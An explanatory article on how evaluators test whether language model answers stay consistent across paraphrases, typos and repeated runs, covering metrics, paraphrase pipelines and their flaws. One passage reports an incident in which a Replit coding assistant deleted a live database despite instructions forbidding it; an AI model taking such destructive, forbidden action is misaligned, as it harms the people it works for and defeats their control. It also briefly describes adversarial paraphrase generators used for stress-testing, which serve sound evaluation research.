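# Testing whether language model answers hold across wordings and users, and what consistency shows about reliability

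## What robustness and consistency mean for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, and products such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions written in everyday language. People word the same question in many ways, so evaluators test whether a model's answers stay consistent when the wording changes but the meaning does not. They also test whether answers stay consistent across users and repeated runs.

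Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave language models sentences with a blank to fill. In one example, a model completed "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with different answers, although the correct answer to both is Showtime, the network that aired the television series. The model gave the same answer to both phrasings when the series was *Seinfeld*. An evaluator who had tried only one of the *Homeland* sentences would not have seen that the answer depended on the wording.

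### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or evaluator gives a model. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) describes as taking the most likely token at every step until that token is the marker that ends the sequence.

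The alternative is to draw the next token at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a *Homeland* sentence the model gives Showtime 60%, HBO 30% and Fox 10%. At temperature 1, the software draws with exactly those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2, Showtime's falls to about 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" is equivalent to greedy decoding.

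Greedy decoding removes the randomness from sampling, but the answer can still depend on the wording, because every token in the prompt affects the probabilities. Suppose a model gives Showtime 41% and HBO 38% when the question says "premiered", but 37% and 40% when it says "originally aired". That shift of a few points means greedy decoding will always choose Showtime for the first wording and HBO for the second. In a longer answer, one changed token near the start also alters the context for all the tokens after it.

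Many tests of rewording use decoding settings meant to remove randomness. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used deterministic decoding, under which the same input should always give the same output, so that they could attribute changes to the wording and not to chance. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, set the temperature to zero for the same purpose. Even with these settings, rounding in computer arithmetic can make identical runs diverge. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that high temperatures can inflate inconsistency, because the software then draws tokens that it would rarely draw otherwise.

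### One accuracy figure and what it mixes

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Marking is simple when the model chooses a letter from A to D. When it writes freely, evaluators often use a model grader, a second language model that judges whether the answer matches the reference answer. Graders also make mistakes. Faghih and colleagues used four of them on their factual questions and accepted a mark only when at least three agreed.

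A benchmark normally puts each question in one wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brittlebench* that the resulting score mixes questions that are hard for the model in any wording with questions it gets right in one wording and wrong in another. A score of 75% could mean that the model reliably answers three quarters of the questions. It could also mean that the model answers every question correctly in three out of four wordings, and that the benchmark happened to sample one wording of each. The score alone cannot distinguish these two models, which would be very different to depend on.

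### Four terms

Consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer, or behaves the same way, across equivalent inputs or repeated runs, whether or not the answer is right. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Reliability is a broader term for how dependably a system does what it should in actual use. It includes consistency and robustness, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds predictable failure and limits on harm. Accuracy has its usual benchmark meaning, the share of answers that are correct.

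Robustness and consistency differ when rewording makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the model is perfectly robust by that measure, though a fifth of its answers have changed. In two small models, Navarro Carranza found that most changes were from right to wrong, but a fair minority were from wrong to right.

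To measure how wording affects a model's answers, evaluators need several wording variants of each question, which differ in form but share a correct answer. A paraphrase is one kind of variant. A perturbation is the operation that produces a variant, such as adding a typo or rephrasing a sentence. After marking the answers, evaluators can compute mean accuracy across wordings (the share correct over all questions and variants), all-wordings accuracy (the share of questions the model gets right in every variant) and any-wording accuracy (the share it gets right in at least one). A wide gap between the last two means that the model gets many questions right in some wordings and wrong in others.

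The table below sorts four systems by these measures. Faghih and colleagues tested three of them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The fourth is a baseline from Elazar and colleagues that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact.

| | Higher mean accuracy | Lower mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | Usually right, in most wordings. Qwen-3 14B, reasoning before it answers: mean 74.3%, all wordings 64.8%, any wording 78.8% | Usually wrong, in the same way each time. Most-common-answer rule: accuracy 23.1%, agreement between wordings 100% |
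| Less consistent | Often right, but the wording matters. GPT-4.1: mean 73.7%, all wordings 58.5%, any wording 85.7% | Often wrong, with scattered successes. Qwen-3 4B: mean 38.6%, all wordings 16.9%, any wording 63.0% |

The two systems on the left have almost the same mean, but the gap between all-wordings and any-wording accuracy is 14 points for one and 27 for the other. The comparison is rough because the scores rest on different numbers of questions (293 and 405), but an ordinary benchmark table would not show a difference of that size. The most-common-answer rule shows that consistency does not ensure accuracy, since it is perfectly consistent and wrong more than three times in four.

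### The word "consistency" in the literature

Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. Some of this research is about logic, such as whether a model that accepts a statement also rejects its negation. Some compares repeated outputs from an identical prompt. The rest, which is closest to the *Homeland* case, compares outputs from equivalent prompts.

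A "consistency" score may measure whether the answers are the same, whether they earn the same mark, or whether they are all correct. The choice matters a good deal for weak models. Faghih and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where its mean accuracy across wordings was 26.6%. Its answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a problem earned different marks in about 11% of cases, but were different numbers in about 45%. Because most of its answers were wrong, scoring only right and wrong would make the model look fairly consistent, even though its wrong answers often differed between wordings.

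Researchers also use the two main terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" only for repeated runs under identical conditions and treat rewording as a matter of "robustness", whereas Elazar and colleagues call agreement across rewordings "consistency". Navarro Carranza defines surface-form robustness as predictions that stay unchanged, but reports a difference in accuracy, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. These choices aren't exactly errors, but they mean that two papers can both report 90% "consistency" and have measured different things.

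### Where the tests came from

The idea of checking for an unchanged output is older than chatbots, and language researchers borrowed it from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that treats a language system as a black box and tests its behavior one ability at a time. In CheckList's invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, then counts how often the output changes. This test needs no answer key, because the tester does not have to know whether a tweet is positive or negative, only that replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change how the system classifies it.

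Among other systems, they tested three commercial products for sentiment analysis, which classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. On tweets about airlines, swapping one place name for another changed the result in 7.0% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the product. Swapping two neighboring letters, as in "thakns" for "thanks", changed it in 5.6% to 10.4%. A research model that scored 94.8% on its standard benchmark still failed 6.4% of the place-name tests. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets overestimate performance because they often contain the same biases as the training data, so shortcuts learned in training also work on the test.

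Invariance tests alone are not enough, because a program that labels every tweet "neutral" passes all of them. CheckList also includes simple cases with known answers, which that program would fail, and directional tests, which check that a change moves the output as expected. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

A year later, Elazar and colleagues studied consistency on facts rather than classification. They assembled 328 sentence patterns expressing 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a series. Experts wrote and checked the patterns, and outside annotators judged 95.5% of a sample to be paraphrases. For relations with a single correct answer, the researchers compared a model's answers across every pair of patterns for the same fact. Nine patterns give 36 pairs, and consistency is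 the share of pairs whose answers agree. They measured correctness separately.

The most consistent model tested was BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanks and does not hold conversations. It was right 48.1% of the time in the standard wording, and its answers agreed in 61.1% of pairs of wordings. It gave the correct answer in every wording for only 29.5% of the facts, and in at least one wording for 65.7%. For more than a third of the facts, then, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording. The test was lenient, because the models could choose only from a list of plausible answers.

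BERT-large is tiny by present standards, and scale has reduced the problem in places but not removed it. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a far larger commercial model, by roughly 2% on a widely used knowledge benchmark.

### Why safety evaluators care

Safety evaluators test a system to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tested. They may try a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, while the public will send millions, nearly all worded differently. To make this prediction, evaluators assume, usually without saying so, that the model will treat a new phrasing of a tested request as it treated the original.

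The assumption can be checked, and it often fails. Faghih and colleagues report that, of the TruthfulQA questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, 22.7% were marked differently in at least one other wording. A pass on one wording is therefore weaker evidence about other wordings than the word "passed" suggests. The same applies to tests of whether a model declines a dangerous request or asks for confirmation before a purchase.

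Consistency also affects what people can do about a model's failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this for the second because its failures aren't tied to particular tasks. If an agent carries out "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan", as in Rabanser and colleagues' example, a customer cannot know which phrase is safe.

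They also cite incidents in which systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments failed in use. In one, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They don't link this failure to wording, but it supports the more general claim that systems with good test scores can still fail seriously in use. Sensitivity to wording is one way that can happen.

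### Ordinary variation and attacks

Users usually word the same question differently because they make typing errors, prefer formal or casual language, or put the clauses in another order. An attacker instead searches for the particular input that makes a system fail. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their account of reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, leaving out attacks, and work on wording tests mostly does the same.

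Neutral and hostile paraphrases can both preserve a question's meaning. They differ in how the tester chooses the wording. Faghih and colleagues had a model rewrite questions using neutral cues, such as reordering clauses or adopting a polite tone. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also requires the correct answer to stay the same, but it instructs its rewriting model to "expose weaknesses of the QA model" and suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

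The meaning of a failure rate depends on how testers chose the variants. If the variants resemble what users write, the rate gives some indication of how often users will encounter a failure. If testers selected variants because they cause failures, the rate mainly reflects how hard the testers searched. Such a test shows that some wordings cause failures, but not how common those wordings are. A model could therefore do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

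Whether a perturbation counts as ordinary depends on who or what writes the inputs. Romanou and colleagues include both typos, which everybody makes, and padding with special characters and line breaks, which few people add deliberately but which software that assembles prompts can easily introduce.

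## Making test inputs that differ in wording and not in meaning

To make wording variants, an evaluator takes a question with a known answer, chooses what to change in the text, produces new versions with a program or a language model, and discards any whose meaning has changed. If a version with a different meaning stays in the test, a model that answers it correctly will look inconsistent.

Such false alarms can be common in metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that, like CheckList's invariance test, changes an input in a known way and checks how the output responds. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers read 967 apparent failures by hand and judged 62% of them real. Faults in the changed input were the most common cause of the false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes a tool for metamorphic testing, reports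 false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the transformation and the task.

### Kinds of perturbation

The table applies the main kinds of change to one invented problem: "A jacket costs 80 dollars. The store cuts its price by 25% and then by 10 dollars. How much does Lee pay?" The answer is 50 dollars, since the first cut lowers the price to 60 dollars and the second takes off another 10.

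| Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "A jakcet costs 80 dollars. The sto re cuts its price ..." |
| Padding characters | Five quotation marks before the question and five after it |
| Added context or persona | "You are a careful accountant." before the question, or "The store opened in 1998." in the middle |
| Option order and labels | "A) 50, B) 52.50" becomes "A) 52.50, B) 50", or the letters become numerals |
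| Synonyms | "The shop lowers its price by 25% ..." |
| Syntax | "Its price is cut by the store by 25% ..." |
| Free paraphrase | "Lee buys an 80-dollar jacket after a store lowers the price, first by 25%, then by 10 dollars. What is the final cost?" |
| Changed names or numbers | "Lee" becomes "Mina", or 80 dollars becomes 120 |

If the options are reordered, the answer key must be updated to match. Changing a name in the problem leaves the answer at 50 dollars, but changing the starting price to 120 dollars makes it 80, so the price change creates a new problem of the same type, not a wording variant. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests paraphrases, which must keep every number and the original answer, separately from number edits, which need a new answer.

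The amount of editing matters as well as the kind. By default, Romanou and colleagues give each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo, a much higher rate than most people's.

### What has to stay the same

In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) counts two texts as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their wording and grammar differ. The texts can be any length, from phrases to whole documents. Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, though every other word stays the same. "Avoid procrastination" gives the same advice as the original without sharing any of its words. Whether two sentences are paraphrases can also depend on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if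 the club is a nightclub.

Evaluators need a criterion that they can apply thousands of times. Faghih and colleagues use roughly the stricter of the two in use, which requires the two questions to be interchangeable. The weaker one requires only that the correct answer stay the same. Romanou and colleagues accept a perturbation if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. Under their rule, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days".

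The weaker criterion, which requires only the same answer, can accept a different question. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" have the same answer, but a model that gets only one right has a gap in its knowledge and hasn't shown sensitivity to wording. Typos and padding can damage a question but are very unlikely to turn it into another one. The risk is greater when a model rewrites the question freely.

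Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four kinds of word-level edits most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It found five in which the edit had changed or removed crucial information. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The few failures followed patterns such as splitting a phrase like "greater than", which can break the logic of a question, or deleting "of" or "to", which can make a relation between two quantities ambiguous.

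### One pipeline from start to finish

Faghih and colleagues first ask GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question. In each request, they include one of their neutral cues about structure or tone and tell the model not to change the meaning.

The next step removes near-copies. A program counts the words that the paraphrase shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8. Without this filter, a generator can pass every check on meaning by changing almost nothing, and any model will then look consistent. *Hallucination-R1* measured the trade-off between preserving meaning and varying the wording on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-4B preserved the meaning in 98% of its paraphrases but scored only 0.40 for diversity, while Qwen2.5-3B preserved it in 65% and scored 0.90. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, preserved it in 96% and scored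 0.88, so a strong generator largely avoids the trade-off.

Each paraphrase then goes through two checks on meaning. In one, GPT-4.1-mini compares it with the original and judges, yes or no, whether the two have the same intent, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other. The same model wrote the paraphrase, so it may miss its own mistakes.

The other check uses a separate model trained to judge entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "We met at the nightclub" entails "We met at the club", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the club could be a tennis club. The filter requires entailment in both directions, with a score of at least 0.75 in each, because a one-way check would pass a paraphrase that had dropped a condition. Only statements can be true or false, so applying entailment to questions is an approximation.

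Finally, five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, probably because word problems contain more conditions that a paraphrase can omit.

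Each GSM8K question had 8.4 paraphrases on average, and the agreement rate was 92.4%. If every disagreement were a bad paraphrase and the bad ones were spread evenly, about half the questions would have at least one (1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 0.49). The true share is probably lower, since bad paraphrases tend to cluster on tricky questions. Bad paraphrases do limited harm to mean accuracy, where each is one wording among many, but they can lower all-wordings accuracy much more, because a single one can make the model fail the whole question.

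Faghih and colleagues tested how much bad paraphrases matter by adding GPT-5 as a second judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. They recalculated how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across paraphrases. That rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama-3 8B. Bad paraphrases may therefore account for half of GPT-4.1-mini's small measured instability, though the difference is only about a dozen questions. They account for little of the instability in Llama-3 8B, which makes many real errors.

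The choice of second judge also had a large effect on how many paraphrases were left. GPT-5 left 7.3 per question and GPT-5.4-mini left 4.4, so two capable models given the same task produced different judgments on a large share of the paraphrases.

### An acceptable variant and a faulty one

The free paraphrase of the jacket problem in the table is acceptable. In it, the store lowers the price "first by 25%, then by 10 dollars", so the answer is still 50 dollars. It shares a little over half its words with the original, well under the limit of 0.8.

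Suppose the generator, told to reorder clauses, writes this: "Lee buys an 80-dollar jacket after a store lowers the price, first by 10 dollars, then by 25%. What is the final cost?" The new order changes the answer, even though the problem reads like the same one. The first cut now leaves 70 dollars, and 25% off that leaves 52.50. Because the answer key still lists 50, a model that correctly answers 52.50 will be marked wrong, while one that ignores the order and answers 50 will get credit for being consistent.

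Simple checks cannot tell the two versions apart, because both contain exactly the same words and so overlap equally with the original. Both also contain the same numbers, so they pass the check in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which compares the numbers in the paraphrase with those in the original. *AgentDiff* (2026) reorders sentences or clauses with a program, then checks that the numbers, units and question words have survived, but this would not catch the swap either. A number check can also be too strict, since it rejects "half an hour" as a paraphrase of "30 minutes".

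Embedding similarity has a related weakness, because a high score shows only that two texts are about the same thing, which is also true of the two jacket problems. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and texts with related content get similar lists. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to model graders and reports an average similarity of 0.93 between versions, above its 0.80 threshold for high similarity. The researchers also had annotators judge whether each pair of prompts required the same task, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. For a math problem, the surest check is to solve both versions.

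### Changing only the words or only the grammar

Free paraphrase changes vocabulary and structure together, so it can't show which of them affected the model. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) built one pipeline to change vocabulary and another to change structure.

Their syntax pipeline uses rules to decide which transformations a sentence allows. A parser, a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence, first finds the subject, object and other constituents of the main clause. An active sentence can be made passive, for instance, only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it", and the main verb is not "have". The last condition prevents results like "A jacket is had by Lee." Llama-3.3-70B then carries out the chosen transformation, leaving embedded clauses unchanged.

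The same model chooses the synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms, and returns a list of every substitution it made. For reading-comprehension questions, it is also told to leave the answer intact in the passage. The paper describes no separate check of the finished variants, and in one of its own examples the model replaced specialist terms despite the instructions. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit".

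The first option is still the best answer, so this variant passes the weaker criterion. But "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a student who had learned the theory by that name could reasonably hesitate over the replacement. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered scores more than changes in syntax did, and substitutions like this one may account for part of the difference.

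### Other ways a variant set goes wrong

Rewording a problem can change its difficulty even when the answer stays the same. Thakur and colleagues show a shopping problem rewritten in a programming style that states the formula for the total cost. The original left the reader to work out that formula, so the new version provides part of the solution, although the model in their example still got it wrong.

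Another of their transformations breaks a problem into smaller questions. The model Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information when given such a variant of their main example, a problem about the combined thickness of four books. The abridged variant printed in the paper contains the smaller questions but none of the measurements. If the full version also omits them, Phi-4 was right and the variant was faulty. This doubt matters because the transformation turned more correct answers into wrong ones than any other in the study. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their model validator with human judgment.

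They reran the process with other models in the supporting roles and measured the share of problems that a model got right originally and wrong in at least one variant. Changing only the generator, which wrote the variants, lowered the average by 1.7 percentage points, from 36.2% to 34.5%. Changing both the validator, which decided which variants to keep, and the grader, which decided which answers to accept, changed the average by 9.7 points.

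An audit of 400 machine paraphrases in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they rarely changed a number, but six stopped in the middle of a sentence. Eight math questions had rewordings that were identical to each other, so they got perfect consistency scores without any test of different wordings.

Machine paraphrases may also be easier to answer than what people write. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model might standardize a question's language, or that models might do better on model-written text. It is less clear whether machine paraphrases are less varied. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) found that students' descriptions of software requirements varied more than those of any model, but the students were composing requirements, not rewording a fixed question. According to *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM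 Query Simulation* (2026), an earlier comparison of search queries found more syntactic variety in model-written queries than in human ones, yet the two sets led to different evaluation results. Measuring how much paraphrases vary is therefore not enough, since they may vary in ways that people's questions don't.

Filters that require exact equivalence narrow the set further, and they tend to remove the wording of people who don't know the technical term. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), a model rewrote a search query about antibiotics that cause nausea as a curious child might put it. The new query referred to "medicine for sickness" that makes the child "throw up". A strict filter should reject this version, because not all medicines are antibiotics and nausea is not vomiting, but a child might well ask it that way and need the same advice.

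The model that generates the paraphrases can also narrow the test set by refusing some questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that a model asked to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions refused 31 of them, typically because of explicit content. That loss is negligible for a test of general knowledge, but a test of harmful requests could lose many more of its items.

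### Whether filtered paraphrases give a lower bound

Faghih and colleagues describe their results as conservative lower bounds on instability, arguing that models whose answers change under carefully checked rewordings are likely to change them at least as much under the broader, messier range of questions real users ask. Whether this follows depends on how instability is measured.

If every tested variant is valid and is something a user might write, all-wordings accuracy over everything users write cannot be higher than the score on the tested sample, because adding wordings can lower this score but never raise it. The effect of adding wordings can be large. In Thakur and colleagues' data, testing a single random variant per problem revealed only 30% of the problems whose result changed somewhere in the full set.

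Invalid variants undermine the argument because they add failures that no valid wording would cause. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell under stricter filtering of the variants, which suggests that this matters in practice, at least for models that rarely fail.

The bound does not follow for averages, even if every variant is valid, because how often users meet a failure depends on how often they use each wording. Suppose a model fails on three of ten tested paraphrases, a rate of 30%. If users choose those three only 5% of the time, and the model handles everything else they write, they will see failures 5% of the time, and the test will have overstated the failure rate sixfold. The test would have understated the rate if users often wrote in ways that the filters had removed.

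Which error is more likely depends on the set. Faghih and colleagues' neutral cues and strict filters probably leave out much of what makes real questions difficult, so their claim is plausible for their own paraphrases. It would be much less plausible for a set with typos in half the words. The claim fails for variants selected to cause errors, even when they pass a check on meaning. *Hallucination-R1* trained two generators to find such variants. On the same TruthfulQA questions, a single paraphrase from the smaller generator made Qwen2.5-3B fail 32% of the time, and one from the larger generator made it fail 48% of the time.

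To make a claim about averages, evaluators need to compare their variants with questions people have written. Search researchers have collections in which many people wrote queries for the same information need, and *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* treats these as the reference for validating machine-written queries. Faghih and colleagues checked whether their paraphrases preserved meaning, but not whether they resembled what users write.

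## Measuring accuracy and agreement across wordings

An evaluator who marks a model's answers to several wordings of each question gets a grid of right and wrong marks, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. Papers summarize such grids in at least nine ways, which can give very different results for the same grid. The invented grid below shows a model's marks on ten questions, each asked in five wordings.

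| Question | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Times right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | right | right | right | right | right | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | right | right | 4 of 5 |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 2 of 5 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 5 |
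| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 40 of 50 |

In the formulas below, k is the number of wordings, c is the number of wordings in which the model gets a question right, p is c/k, and a is mean accuracy. Every average is over questions.

| Score | Formula | What it measures | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy across wordings | a = average of p | Chance of a right answer to a random question in a random wording | 80% |
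| Best-to-worst spread | highest column accuracy − lowest | How much the benchmark score depends on which wording the tester picks | 20 points |
| Majority-vote accuracy | share of questions with p > 1/2 | How many questions the model gets right in most wordings | 80% |
| All-wordings accuracy | share with p = 1 | How many it gets right in every wording tested | 60% |
| Any-wording accuracy | share with p > 0 | How many it gets right in at least one | 90% |
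| Flip rate, right to wrong | of questions right in the original, share wrong by majority vote | How often a pass on the original misleads | 12.5% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | of questions wrong in the original, share right by majority vote | How often a fail on the original misleads | 50% |
| Pairwise disagreement in correctness | average of 2c(k − c) / [k(k − 1)] | Chance that two different wordings of a question earn different marks | 14% |
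| Brittleness score | average of p(1 − p), divided by a(1 − a) | Share of the variance in correctness that lies within questions | 35% |

### Averages, votes and flips

Majority-vote accuracy counts each question as entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on most of its answers. Questions 7 and 8 gain a fifth of a point each and question 9 loses two fifths, so the total happens to match the mean. A strong model's majority-vote accuracy is usually higher than its mean accuracy, because it answers most of its unstable questions correctly more often than not. Faghih and colleagues report a mean of 89.7% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K and a majority-vote accuracy of 93.6%. The mean is closer to the accuracy a user gets by asking once, in one wording.

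The vote can also count answers instead of marks. Suppose the right answer to question 9 is 18, and the three wordings that fail produce 12, 15 and 20. Most of the marks are "wrong", but the most common answer is 18, so a vote over answers gets the question right and majority-vote accuracy rises to 90%. Faghih and colleagues allow both versions in their definition, so readers have to check which one a figure uses.

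Counting flips can show that individual answers changed even when average accuracy did not. In the example, the original wording and the majority vote both score 80%, but question 8 goes from wrong to right and question 9 from right to wrong. Each flip rate represents one question, and the rates differ (12.5% for right to wrong, 50% for wrong to right) only because the model got eight questions right in the original wording and two wrong.

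The same cancellation occurred when Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 1.7B on 385 TruthfulQA questions. The model scored 16.9% both in the original wording and by majority vote, but 33.8% of its right answers became wrong under the vote and 6.9% of its other answers became right. Those rates work out to 22 questions in each direction.

They also report a "mismatch rate" of 23.1% for this model, the share of questions whose label in the original wording differs from the majority label. The graders used three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted). Of the 89 mismatched questions, 44 changed between right and not right, and on the other 45 the model moved between giving a wrong answer and giving none. Accuracy doesn't measure that second kind of change, which matters because a user can look elsewhere after "I don't know" but may act on a wrong answer.

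Flip rates also depend on what the original is compared with. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 got right in the original wording, 5.8% were wrong by majority vote, while about four times as many changed label in at least one other wording. In the ten-question example, the two rates are one in eight and two in eight.

### The worst wording for a benchmark and for each question

"Worst-case accuracy" can mean two things. An evaluator can apply each wording to the whole benchmark and report the lowest accuracy, which is 70% in the example. Or the evaluator can pick the worst wording separately for each question, which gives the all-wordings accuracy of 60%. The second figure can never be higher than the first, because a different wording can cause the error on each question.

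The whole-benchmark version suits perturbations that apply to every question in the same way, such as changes to the prompt template, which is the fixed text around each question. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) credits Sclar and colleagues with the name "performance spread" for the gap between the best and worst templates. Romanou and colleagues report both this gap and the largest drop from the unaltered benchmark. With padding characters, Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop averaged 1.9 points and its gap averaged 3.3. Padding with quotation marks lowered its score from 78.6% to 76.8%, but padding with spaces raised it to 80.1%.

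Individual answers can change with the wording even when the spread is small. Suppose the model had answered question 9 correctly in wording 2 instead of wording 3. Every wording would then score 80%, and the spread would fall from 20 points to zero. All the other scores in the table would stay the same, and the answers to three questions in ten would still depend on the wording.

When paraphrases are written separately for each question, "wording 2" of one question is unrelated to "wording 2" of another, so a score for "wording 2" across all questions means little. Cao, Cai and colleagues therefore chose the best and worst wording for each query separately in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). They took requests like those people send to chatbots, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and reviewed the paraphrases by hand. A model grader compared each answer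 with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2 over all eleven wordings of each request. It scored 9.4 with the worst wording of each request and 54.9 with the best, slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. In one example, a smaller Llama model was asked to judge from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. Its answer, that the email probably was spam, scored 0.99 out of 1. When the request was reworded to "ascertain" whether the email "should be categorized as spam", the model answered no and scored 0.0005.

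These models are old, but the scoring problem still applies. The lowest of eleven scores can reflect an overly harsh grade as well as a worse answer, so grading noise widens the measured gap. Cao and colleagues also couldn't find a fixed set of bad wordings to test or avoid. The same paraphrase was the worst for all three Llama models in only about 2% of cases, and almost never for all seven models. A worst-case score therefore applies only to the model and the set of wordings tested.

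### How the number of wordings changes the scores

Extra wordings can never raise all-wordings accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy. Cao and colleagues measured how fast the gap between worst and best grows as wordings are added by taking every possible subset of their eleven wordings and averaging the worst and best scores for each subset size. The table below gives their results, along with the same calculation for the ten-question example.

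| Wordings per question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: all-wordings accuracy | 80% | 73% | 68% | 64% | 60% | |
| Example: any-wording accuracy | 80% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 90% | |
| Llama-2-70B-chat: worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat: best score | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 54.9 |

Every column of the table describes the same model, but its reliability could be reported as 80% or 60%, and its worst score as 21 or 9, depending on how many wordings were tested. A figure for all wordings therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many there were. The curves do flatten, which is why Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases sufficient, but adding the last wording still widened the gap between the best and worst scores by 1.3 points, so the worst score could fall below 9.4 with more wordings.

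*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a similar pattern for the answers themselves. The number of distinct answers kept growing as the researchers added up to five paraphrases of the original question. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curve, which suggests the growth came from the number of paraphrases and not from one or two unusual ones.

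A question with twelve paraphrases gives a model more chances to fail than a question with three, so all-wordings accuracy partly depends on how many paraphrases survived filtering. When Faghih and colleagues filtered their GSM8K paraphrases more strictly, fewer were left per question. That reduction alone would tend to raise all-wordings accuracy, even if every discarded paraphrase had been sound. Evaluators can avoid this problem by drawing the same number of wordings for every question and averaging over many draws.

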